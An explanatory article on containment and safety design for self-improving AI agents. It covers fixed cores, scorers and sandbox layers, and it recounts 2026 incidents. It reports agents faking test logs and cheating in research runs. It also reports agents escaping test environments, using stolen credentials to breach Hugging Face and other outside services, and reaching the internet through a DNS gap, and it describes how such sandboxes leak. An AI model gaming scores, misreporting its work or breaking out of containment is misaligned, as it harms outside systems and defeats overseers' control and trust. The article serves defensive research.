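# Safety practices for self-improving AI experiments, and the release of their code and weights

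## What a self-improving AI experiment is and what can go wrong

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, prompts, tools or weights, tests the changed version, and keeps the changes that improve the test results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO relied heavily on its user to discard bad rules, and researchers still have to decide who or what does that job.

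Current systems are built around a foundation model, the large trained model that does the reasoning and writing. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. On its own, the model keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on anything. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold (many engineers call it a harness), which is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Self-improvement is a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold that results from the agent's own activity, so notes that vanish when a task ends do not count.

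An experiment puts such an agent in a loop, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. The agent must not be able to change the loop's scorer, budget or access rules, which together are called the fixed core.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on a coding agent, a program that reads, writes and executes code. The run started with one simple agent in an archive, and later versions were added to it. The first agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files, and the foundation model chose between them at each step.

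Each cycle begins with a weighted random draw of a parent. If *a* is the share of test tasks an agent has solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent with no children that solves only 20% gets about 0.05. Weak agents are never excluded from the draw, and this one still has a real chance of being picked.

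Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, then proposes one general improvement, written like an issue report for a software project. The parent makes this change to its own Python code, which produces a child. o1 sees the benchmark's private tests, but the coding agent does not while it is being scored. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorized answers.

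The child then goes through testing in stages, because testing is expensive. The first 10 tasks show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, a child got another 140 tasks if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked in the archive's top two.

The acceptance gate, meaning the fixed checks a self-made change must pass before the system adopts it, is surprisingly lenient. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children had that basic ability. Zhang and colleagues monitored the run and kept the lineage, a record of each version's parent and every change made to it, but a child could become a parent without human approval.

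Over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, the score on a SWE-bench subset rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits behind these gains were features a competent engineer might add, such as viewing a file by line range, replacing a single string instead of overwriting the whole file, and retrying when a patch changed only the test files.

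These results are from 2025 and are now out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system at 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system uses a different foundation model, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better self-improvement loops.

On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the small set of tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The small set was no easier for the starting agent, which scored 14.0% on it and 14.2% on the full benchmark. When an agent is chosen for its high score on a few dozen tasks, that score overstates its ability. Experimenters therefore need held-out tasks, which they keep from the system while it improves and use afterwards to check that a gain is real.

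To test how much of the gain comes from self-improvement itself, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. A version that kept only the latest agent, with no archive of earlier ones, reached 23.0%. On these numbers, keeping the archive matters more than letting improved agents do the editing, though the only repeat runs they report are on Polyglot.

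The foundation model stayed frozen throughout. The agents called it through a company's interface and could not change its weights. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed. (*Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on the same system, makes the mechanism that generates new modifications editable as well.) Because the gains are in the scaffold, they can transfer to another model with the code, but unevenly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent, moved to the same model, gained only 1.2 points, from 35.6% to 36.8%.

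### Why tests replaced proofs

The name refers to a much stricter design that Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which is a formula for how much future success is worth. A proof searcher then works through candidate rewrites until it can prove that switching to one now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available given the axioms and resources. The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, however good.

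Almost no change to an agent built on a foundation model could be proved beneficial. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seemingly useful testing tool for a coding agent. Whether it helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms for proving such effects, so Zhang and colleagues run the modified agent and score it, much as mutations undergo natural selection without being checked in advance.

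A proof in Schmidhuber's sense covers all expected future reward, as the axioms define it, while a test covers only the tasks it contains. If a benchmark doesn't check whether an agent leaves other people's files alone, a child agent that damages them loses no points. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators" of progress. Once tests decide which agents survive, most of the assurance that the proof provided has to come from the tests and whatever protects them.

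### Three kinds of self-improvement

CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that some leading companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for AI that does all of the development alone. For safety purposes, it is more useful to distinguish experiments by what changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, both from 2025, change their own scaffolds. The Self-Improving Coding Agent edits its own codebase, and its score on a random subset of SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

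Other systems change the weights, usually through further training on data the model produced itself. In November 2026, two preprints described methods that change the weights without further training. In Zhang and Li's *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model inspects its own weights and writes a program that constructs a small edit to them. The experiment grades each candidate edit once on a hidden set of problems and merges the best one that improves on the current model. The edited model then writes the next candidates. Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden set rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On a separate test set that the loop never used, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, again a smaller gain than on the tasks used for selection.

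Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors report a larger effect in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a gain of 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems for a model with 27 billion weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), that was the best of eight reported sessions, five of which ended with the model withdrawing its edit. The three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

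The third kind happens inside AI companies, where AI systems do part of the research that produces the next model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said publicly in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes one such project, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent roughly 60 hours trying more than 50 ideas to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. People chose the problem, supplied the models and computing power, and judged the results.

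Observers disagree about whether this amounts to a feedback loop. Some see the early stages of one, while others see fairly ordinary tools in human-driven work, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

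Safety practices come out of particular experiments, and it helps to know which.

| Practice | Kind of self-improvement behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with time limits and little network access | Scaffold | Zhang and colleagues |
| Edits confined to the agent's own code, with the selection rules out of reach | Scaffold | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lineage of code changes, with the option of rolling back | Scaffold | Zhang and colleagues |
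| Grading each candidate once on hidden problems before merging it | Weights | Zhang and Li |
| A person's approval for every self-made model | Weights | Fan, Liu and co-authors, who recommend it |
| People set the goal and judge the result, with monitoring of research runs for cheating | Successor models | Anthropic |

Some of these precautions suit more kinds of experiment than others. Hidden test problems make sense in all of them. Lineage is most useful where a reviewer can read the change, as with Python code. A change to weights is a large set of numbers that is hard to interpret. In Zhang and Li's setup a reviewer could read the program that made the edit, but that would not reveal how the edited model behaves on other tasks. Sandboxing is harder to apply to the third kind. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside a lab have insider-level access to its most sensitive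 code, data and models, which is more or less the access a sandbox is meant to deny. *HELIX* (2026) improves model and harness together, and an experiment that combines categories in this way needs both sets of precautions.

### Four ways of going wrong

The most obvious danger is damage outside the experiment. A coding agent runs commands that no person has read, and a self-improving one runs them through tools it wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. They credit the sandbox and the limits of the foundation models at the time, but the second protection will weaken as models improve. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* describes two failures at OpenAI in 2026. During a cybersecurity test, agents breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and OpenAI quarantined the model weights and delayed the relevant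 training runs. In September another agent reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. Both cases depended on isolation in the same way as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although neither was that kind of experiment.

Another risk is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that a self-improving agent faked a log of tests it had never run. Anthropic's monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated research runs, or about 2.4%. Because the self-improvement loop favours whatever scores highest, a rare trick that inflates the score is much more likely to survive than its rarity suggests.

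Harmful changes can also pass from parent to child. The Darwin Gödel Machine checks that a child works and measures how well it codes, so a defect that affects neither will enter the archive and pass to the child's descendants. A defect that lowers the score can also be passed on, because weak agents can still be chosen as parents. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents. The defect may come from a mistake or, as *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) warns, from a benchmark that someone has deliberately poisoned. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses the related problem of safety failures that persist while the agent improves.

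The last risk is that other people misuse the system after its release. Zhang and colleagues published their code, acknowledged that stronger coding agents could help someone write harmful programs, and discouraged anyone from running the system without a sandbox. Once code is public, a developer can do little more than discourage misuse. Weights are a separate concern, and Cybernews reports that researchers fear leaked model files would let anyone run a powerful closed system independently. The code of the Darwin Gödel Machine does not include the weights of the models it used, so anyone who runs it still needs to obtain a foundation model.

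## Deciding what the system may change and what stays fixed

Before a self-improving experiment starts, researchers have to decide which parts the system can edit and which stay fixed. Most later precautions depend on this choice, because an agent that can rewrite its scorer or overwrite the file containing its spending limit can bypass both. *Hyperagents* points out that some parts always stay fixed, even if they are only the hardware, the execution environment and the objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

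### Three places to draw the line

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent edits its own code but does not change the step in which a separate model writes instructions for improving the agent. The researchers wrote the prompt for that step by hand.

*Hyperagents* makes this step editable. Its system, DGM-Hyperagents, has a task agent, which solves the test tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies the task agent and itself. The two form a single editable program, the hyperagent. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and it has to develop any better procedure on its own.

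The Infinity Machine (Ganesan, 2026) is a research agent that one person built and ran on problems in mathematics, quantum information, astronomy and chip design. It has an editable "genome" and a fixed "kernel". The genome holds the prompts, the tools, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs and the meta agent's own procedure. The kernel holds the scorers, the acceptance gate, the version history, the budget controls and the rules for choosing search strategies. Agents work in sandboxes that contain the genome but not the kernel, and the kernel rejects any edit that touches its own files.

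| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment | Fixed |
| Scorer and test tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed once the search starts |
| Acceptance gate | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
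| Limits on rounds, time or money | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Foundation model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The Infinity Machine is more useful as a design than as proof that the design works. The single-author preprint includes no repeated runs, and Ganesan reports no evidence yet that the system improves itself. The system's one self-written update failed the acceptance gate on cost, so every research result came from the original genome.

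### Applying the rule to borderline items

Ganesan credits the rule for dividing genome from kernel to a July 2026 blog post by Lilian Weng. The agent may edit anything it could legitimately want to change, but not "whatever would let it change its own grade". Scorers and prompts are easy to classify under this rule, while memory, logging code, the test runner and the spending limit take more thought.

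The system can be allowed to edit its memory, because memory influences what later versions try but the scorer still grades the result. In one run of DGM-Hyperagents, where the task was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected a paper, the hyperagent noted that one earlier version had been too harsh and a later one far too lenient. Its descendants consulted these notes before making further changes. A wrong note could mislead many descendants. Each lesson in The Infinity Machine's playbook therefore lists the runs that support it and a level of confidence, which rises or falls with the results of later runs that use the lesson. The agent can write the lessons, but the kernel keeps the record of rewards.

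An experiment needs two separate logs, one that the agent can edit and one that it cannot. DGM-Hyperagents can edit its own logging code, and one hyperagent used this to build a tracker that compared scores across generations. This is harmless as long as nobody uses the tracker to grade the agent. Reviewers need the second log because an agent can fake its own, as one did when it logged tests it had never run. The Infinity Machine's kernel therefore records tool calls itself and ignores the agent's account of what it ran.

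Similarly, a coding agent should be free to write and run its own tests, but the runner that produces its score belongs in the fixed core. When an agent in the Infinity Machine asks for a new tool, a subagent writes the tool and its tests, and the kernel runs those tests again before the agent may use the tool. This confirms that the tool passes, but not that the tests are any good, since the same subagent wrote both.

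A spending limit can affect grades because an agent that can buy more attempts can often get a higher score. DGM-Hyperagents fixes the number of rounds and the time allowed for each, but an evolved agent may call the foundation model more often within a round than its ancestors did, so the computing power used per round can vary. The Infinity Machine checks spending before every model call. Ganesan added a cap for individual runs after one run cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The agent can safely see how much budget remains, as long as it cannot raise the limit. One hyperagent wrote code that favoured ambitious changes early in the experiment and cautious ones near the end.

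The rule is hardest to apply when an agent writes the scorer, the program that grades solutions. In its autonomous mode, the Infinity Machine receives only a research goal, and an agent chooses the problem and writes the scorer. Before the search for solutions starts, the kernel runs the scorer on cases with known answers, and another agent tries to fool it. The agents that search for solutions cannot edit the scorer.

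These checks missed a basic error in one of the three autonomous runs. The task was to build a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 inputs in order, with as few comparators as possible. The scorer gave better networks lower scores. The starting network, with 186 comparators, scored 1.0, while the record of 180 scored 0.455 and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. No agent found a network with 179, so the mistake did not affect the outcome. Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task and caught it before any agent ran. Putting a scorer in the fixed core keeps the system from corrupting it but also means the system cannot repair it, so someone should check before launch that a better solution gets a better score.

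### What an editable improvement procedure gains

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at the test tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This makes sense for programming, but *Hyperagents* gives poetry as a case where it fails, since writing better poems does not make an agent better at editing code.

The researchers tested the point on two other tasks: predicting conference decisions on papers, and writing reward functions, the formulas that define what a simulated four-legged robot should learn. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median test score of 0.0 on both. After the researchers rewrote its instruction step by hand for these tasks, it scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots. DGM-Hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372 without that tailoring. With five runs per method, its lead over the hand-tailored version was not statistically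 significant. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, DGM-Hyperagents and the original system improved by similar amounts. On this evidence, an editable procedure saves people the work of tailoring it, but may not beat one they have tailored well.

The strongest evidence for opening the procedure comes from a transfer test. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They measured progress with a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k:

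imp@k = (test score of the best agent produced within k rounds) − (test score of the starting agent)

The researchers used validation tasks, separate from the test tasks, to select the best agent. They kept the meta agent frozen for all 50 rounds, so the result reflects what it had learned before the move. They also moved each half of the hyperagent separately to find out which half mattered.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
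|---|---:|---:|
| Neither agent | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both agents | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The transferred meta agent accounted for nearly all of the gain. In a similar test, agents from the hand-tailored Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0. *Hyperagents* credits the transferred meta agents' success to general features they had developed, such as memory and performance tracking, but it did not test those features individually.

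The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the foundation model could not grade mathematics at all, so some of the 0.630 gain came from learning how to submit an answer. An existing hand-built grader scored higher, at 0.670, on the same test. When the meta agent could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. Transfer clearly gave the system a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score.

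An improvement procedure that works on a new task also matters for containment, because people can copy it from one experiment into another. Its code deserves the same review as the best-scoring task agent, even though the procedure never appears on a leaderboard.

### What the fixed parts cost

*Hyperagents* states that fixing parent selection and evaluation "improves experimental stability and safety, but limits full self-modifiability". If the scorer changed halfway through a run, nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a better agent or an easier test. But keeping these parts fixed also prevents the system from finding a better way to choose parents or tasks. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation stayed the same.

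A preliminary side experiment tested how much the fixed choice of parents was costing. It began by picking parents at random and let the hyperagents rewrite the rule. Within the first few rounds of every run, they replaced the random draw with a version of a standard method called an upper confidence bound:

priority = s + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here *s* is an agent's normalized score, *n* is the number of its children, *N* is the total number of children and *c* sets how much the search favours agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and explored more when progress stalled.

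The average test score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random parent selection, 0.491 with the self-modified rule and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. So far, there is no sign that keeping the parent-selection rule fixed lowers performance.

Letting the system change how parents are selected would create a new risk, however. In the side experiment, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents, so a defect in one agent's selection code could affect which lineages continued. An agent could also favour its own descendants without changing the scorer. Because parent selection determines what effect a grade has, it is safer to treat it as part of the fixed core.

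The Infinity Machine gives a clearer example of a fixed part hindering the system. Its kernel assigns each agent a named search strategy from a menu. Over the first 16 runs, one strategy had an average reward of 0.4 in five tries, while all the others had zero reward in 11. When the starting solution was already a record, agents assigned two cautious strategies returned it unchanged. Ganesan rewrote the menu because the system could not. The first mathematics session after the change improved a published bound in quantum computing from 12 to 10. Ganesan counts the new menu as the operator's work and says the obvious next step is to let the system propose strategies through the gate.

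The system also could not fix a bug in the kernel, so lessons from the first 16 runs did not reach its memory until a person fixed the code that collected them. An operator who chooses a large fixed core has to maintain it, and should record each change so that readers can separate the system's progress from the operator's. This extra work seems justified as long as no system has shown that it can make such changes better than people do.

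There is also a mathematical reason to limit what the system may change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that changes its own learning process can still learn reliably from limited data. They measure capacity with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. A family with high capacity can fit a small test perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new cases.

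Their example is a learner that separates points on a line using a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that seems to help. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labelling of *d* + 1 distinct points, so at degree 59 it can fit any labels on 60 points, including random ones. Each increase seems to help, but by then a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

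Wang and colleagues prove that learning guarantees that hold for any data distribution survive self-modification if and only if the full set of versions the agent could become has a fixed bound on its capacity. Bounding each version separately is not enough, because the agent chooses from the whole set. They propose accepting a change only if it improves a validation score by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap tied to the amount of training data.

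The theorem assumes independent examples from an unchanging source and a validation set independent of the training data. A loop that scores hundreds of agents on the same 60 tasks does not meet those conditions, and nobody knows how to calculate the capacity of a coding agent with a shell. Still, a rising score is weaker evidence when the system has had more ways to change itself, so an experiment that lets the system change more of its parts needs more held-out tasks.

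### When the weights can change

Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out because of the computing it would require and the added complexity. *Hyperagents* lists several systems that do update their weights using data they generate or their own interactions, including *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025). A model that trains on data it generates first writes examples, then a training program adjusts the weights to fit them, and the adjusted model takes the test.

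When a system can also change its model's weights, the designers have more parts to classify, including the generated data, the training program and the saved copies of the weights. They also lose a protection that scaffold experiments have by default. An agent with a frozen model can rewrite its prompts and tools, but the model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour, can weaken those refusals even when nobody intends it to.

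The rule about grades still applies here and has further consequences. Any model that helps with grading has to be a separate frozen copy, because otherwise each round of training changes the grader along with the agent. Held-out tasks must also stay out of the generated data, because once a model has learned an answer, deleting the file that contained it does not remove it from the weights. The check that compares generated examples with held-out tasks therefore belongs in the fixed core, even if the agent chooses what examples to write.

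One of the Infinity Machine's tasks shows how to keep a scorer independent of a training process that agents can edit, although the agents there designed small language models, with up to 20 million weights, rather than retraining themselves. The scorer retrained each candidate from its code instead of accepting finished weights. It used one graphics processor and one billion tokens (short pieces of text) from a prescribed dataset, so an agent could not win by secretly using more data or computing power. The error fell from 1.3376 to 1.2716 bits per byte, still well above the target of 1.0658.

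Retraining every candidate is practical for a model that small, but far too expensive for most foundation models. For those, the fixed core should include at least the original weights, an unmodified copy of the training program and a complete record of the data used in each update, so that someone can repeat a sample of the updates and compare the results.

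## Building and testing the sandbox

Putting the scorer and the spending limit in the fixed core helps only if the agent cannot access them. A coding agent with a shell can try any command, so its environment has to make forbidden commands fail. Researchers build sandboxes in layers because each layer stops only some kinds of damage.

### What each layer stops and leaves open

The first layer is a container or a virtual machine. A container gives a program its own files and list of running processes, but shares the core of the host computer's operating system with other programs. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, so a program that takes over that system must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Containers start quickly, which suits an experiment with hundreds of short runs, and they stop ordinary accidents such as an agent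 deleting the wrong directory. But code written by a model that is good at finding security flaws might escape through the shared core, so it makes sense to run each container inside a small virtual machine.

Neither kind of isolation protects what the researcher deliberately shares with the agent. This soon becomes a problem with SWE-bench, where each test task normally runs in its own container. If the agent has to start those containers itself, it needs access to the program that manages them, and direct access to that program usually gives it control of the host. It is safer for the agent to submit its patch and for the outer loop to start the containers.

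Each run should also get a fresh environment, which the outer loop builds from the same saved image and destroys when the run ends. This removes any background programs, altered settings and stray files the run created, and ensures that every version of the agent is tested under the same conditions.

A self-improving system carries the agent's code, notes and logs from one run to the next, even if each run starts in a fresh environment. In *Hyperagents*, the agent that makes the changes can read the entire archive of earlier agents and their results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit itself after reading another lineage's log of the same task. A log may contain text from a test repository or an earlier agent's false conclusion, which can then influence other lineages. The loop can limit this influence by copying out only a short list of expected files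 and by giving the next run a read-only archive.

A read-only file system keeps the agent from changing the system's programs and libraries during a run. The researcher gives the agent one writable directory to work in, with a size limit. The agent can still read everything, so if held-out tasks sit in a read-only folder, it can copy the answers even though it cannot change them. Ganesan therefore keeps the Infinity Machine's hidden test data, like its kernel, outside the sandbox. With a read-only system and no network, the agent cannot easily install a missing package, so the researcher has to put everything the agent is likely to need into the image beforehand.

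Of all these settings, turning off the network probably does the most to protect people outside the experiment. It also keeps the agent from downloading published solutions to its test tasks. But the agent needs a foundation model, which often runs on a company's servers. A relay outside the sandbox can accept the agent's request, add the access key, and forward it only to the model provider. Self-improving scaffolds especially need a relay because the agent is often allowed to rewrite the code that calls the model. A group with suitable hardware can instead host an open-weight model itself, which removes the need for an outside connection. Liu and colleagues evolved their agents with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is small enough to make this practical.

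Researchers who cut off a sandbox's internet access can easily overlook two openings. The domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up addresses, may keep working when ordinary web traffic is blocked. Researchers also tend to leave a package server reachable so that agents can install software, and that server may have its own internet connection.

Passwords, access keys and cloud tokens should stay outside the sandbox. If an agent finds a working key and has any outside connection, it can act on other systems with the key owner's permissions. Keys can be left in easily overlooked places, such as environment settings or a code repository's configuration. If a relay outside the sandbox holds the key, the agent never needs to see it. The agent can still misuse the relay by sending private data to the model provider or running up a bill, so the key should work for only one model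 and have a spending limit.

Limits on time, memory and the number of processes keep a runaway program from freezing the computer, and a spending limit caps the bill. These limits do not prevent damage that takes only a few seconds. In the Infinity Machine, an agent working on a solution has about an hour and, by default, $4 of model use. Since the limit can end a run at any moment, the agent has to keep its current solution saved.

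A program outside the sandbox has to enforce these limits, and it has to keep running after the researcher's terminal closes. Ganesan lost one run when the shell that had started its session died. It would be worse if the supervising program stopped and the agent kept working, so the agent's run should end whenever that program stops.

Solutions should be scored in a separate environment from the agent's. The Infinity Machine's kernel takes the finished solution out of the agent's sandbox and scores it in another, so a background program or altered library in the first sandbox cannot affect the result. But the solution is often a program too, and the scorer has to run it in the only environment that contains the hidden test data. The scoring environment therefore needs the same restrictions as the agent's sandbox, and it should return only the score to the agent.

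### What published experiments report

Published accounts differ a good deal in how many of these layers they mention.

| Experiment | Containment reported |
|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sandbox, time limits, little network access, people monitoring the run |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Sandbox, human oversight, a fixed number of rounds and a time limit for each |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | None in the description of the method |
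| Infinity Machine, agents that search for solutions | Fresh sandbox for each run, network off, read-only system files, no kernel files or hidden data inside, limits on time and spending, separate scoring |
| Infinity Machine, scout and auditor | Fresh sandbox for each run, network on |

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a forerunner of these systems, uses one agent to write the code of others. Hu, Lu and Clune released the ADAS code with a warning that it executes untrusted programs written by a model, but left users to decide how to build a sandbox.

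The Infinity Machine makes exceptions for agents that can't do their work inside a sealed sandbox. The scout, which chooses the problem and writes the scorer in autonomous mode, has to search catalogues and papers online. The auditor, which tries to fool that scorer, also goes online to confirm that the problem is still open and the record is current. The kernel tests the scorer offline, and an agent that never sees the scorer does a final check of the solution, also offline.

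This arrangement protects the result fairly well. It protects people outside the experiment less, because two agents still have a live internet connection. Outside text can also enter the experiment through the scout, which writes the task that every later agent works from. A group reusing the design could give the scout saved copies of the catalogues it needs, or limit it to a list of permitted sites.

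Every measure in the table is declared, meaning that the researchers state what they set up. A declared measure may work well, but a configuration file with the network set to off doesn't prove that a connection will fail, and neither does good behaviour by the agents. Zhang and colleagues saw nothing harmful from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which is reassuring about those agents but is very little evidence of whether the sandbox would have contained one that tried to leave.

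Ganesan's kernel does test one boundary each time the system edits itself. Before accepting the edit, the kernel checks that its own files are byte-for-byte identical to the originals and that the edit touches at most 12 files, all in the editable part. These checks detect tampering with the kernel, but not an agent that escapes its container and leaves the kernel alone.

Most of the evidence on whether isolation holds under pressure comes from the large AI companies, and much of it comes from their failures.

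### The failures of 2026

These incidents happened during training runs and during security evaluations, where a model's task is to break into a practice target. None involved an agent rewriting its own scaffold.

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and additional vulnerabilities, apparently to find the test's answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

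OpenAI later explained that its sandboxes at the time were isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and that it disabled their internet access for some tasks. To let models install software, however, it gave them access to a package service that it hosted internally, so even an "offline" task was connected to that service. In most settings, OpenAI also meant its agents to be isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

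OpenAI acknowledges in its incident report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, it ran into their safety restrictions and switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A group that expects to investigate its own incidents should find out in advance whether its usual model will help analyse the logs.

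OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. In the meantime, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when no one needs them.

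The news led Anthropic to review its own evaluations, where it found three cases of Claude entering real third-party systems, according to 程's *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026), written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic therefore learned of some of them months late, and only because another company's incident prompted the review. 程 also reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website during testing in July, read information there and altered a database.

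In a routine cyber evaluation that began on July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It also switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking requests to measure what the model could do without them. The instructions listed the practice networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but agents still went out of bounds. Of the 19 events AISI identified, OpenAI attributes two to its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another company's models.

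By September, OpenAI had moved frontier training offline, and its models browsed stored copies of web pages. On September 20, an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Because OpenAI had not filtered DNS requests strictly enough, the model was able to reach an external chatbot, which was not part of its task, but it still failed to identify the person.

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the improper internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop that staff were counting on never happened, which left them unsure what to do. OpenAI afterwards added blocks in two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and paused frontier training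 for 11 days.

OpenAI already had a rule for this situation, announced in August, that a team should pause an activity if it cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Nothing stopped the run, even though the alert arrived in good time and a person was reading it.

### What carries over to a self-improvement experiment

A small group evolving a coding agent starts from a safer position than these companies did. Nobody asks its agent to attack anything, and the group probably uses a released model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. AISI's 19 events are not a sound estimate of how often a coding agent will leave its sandbox.

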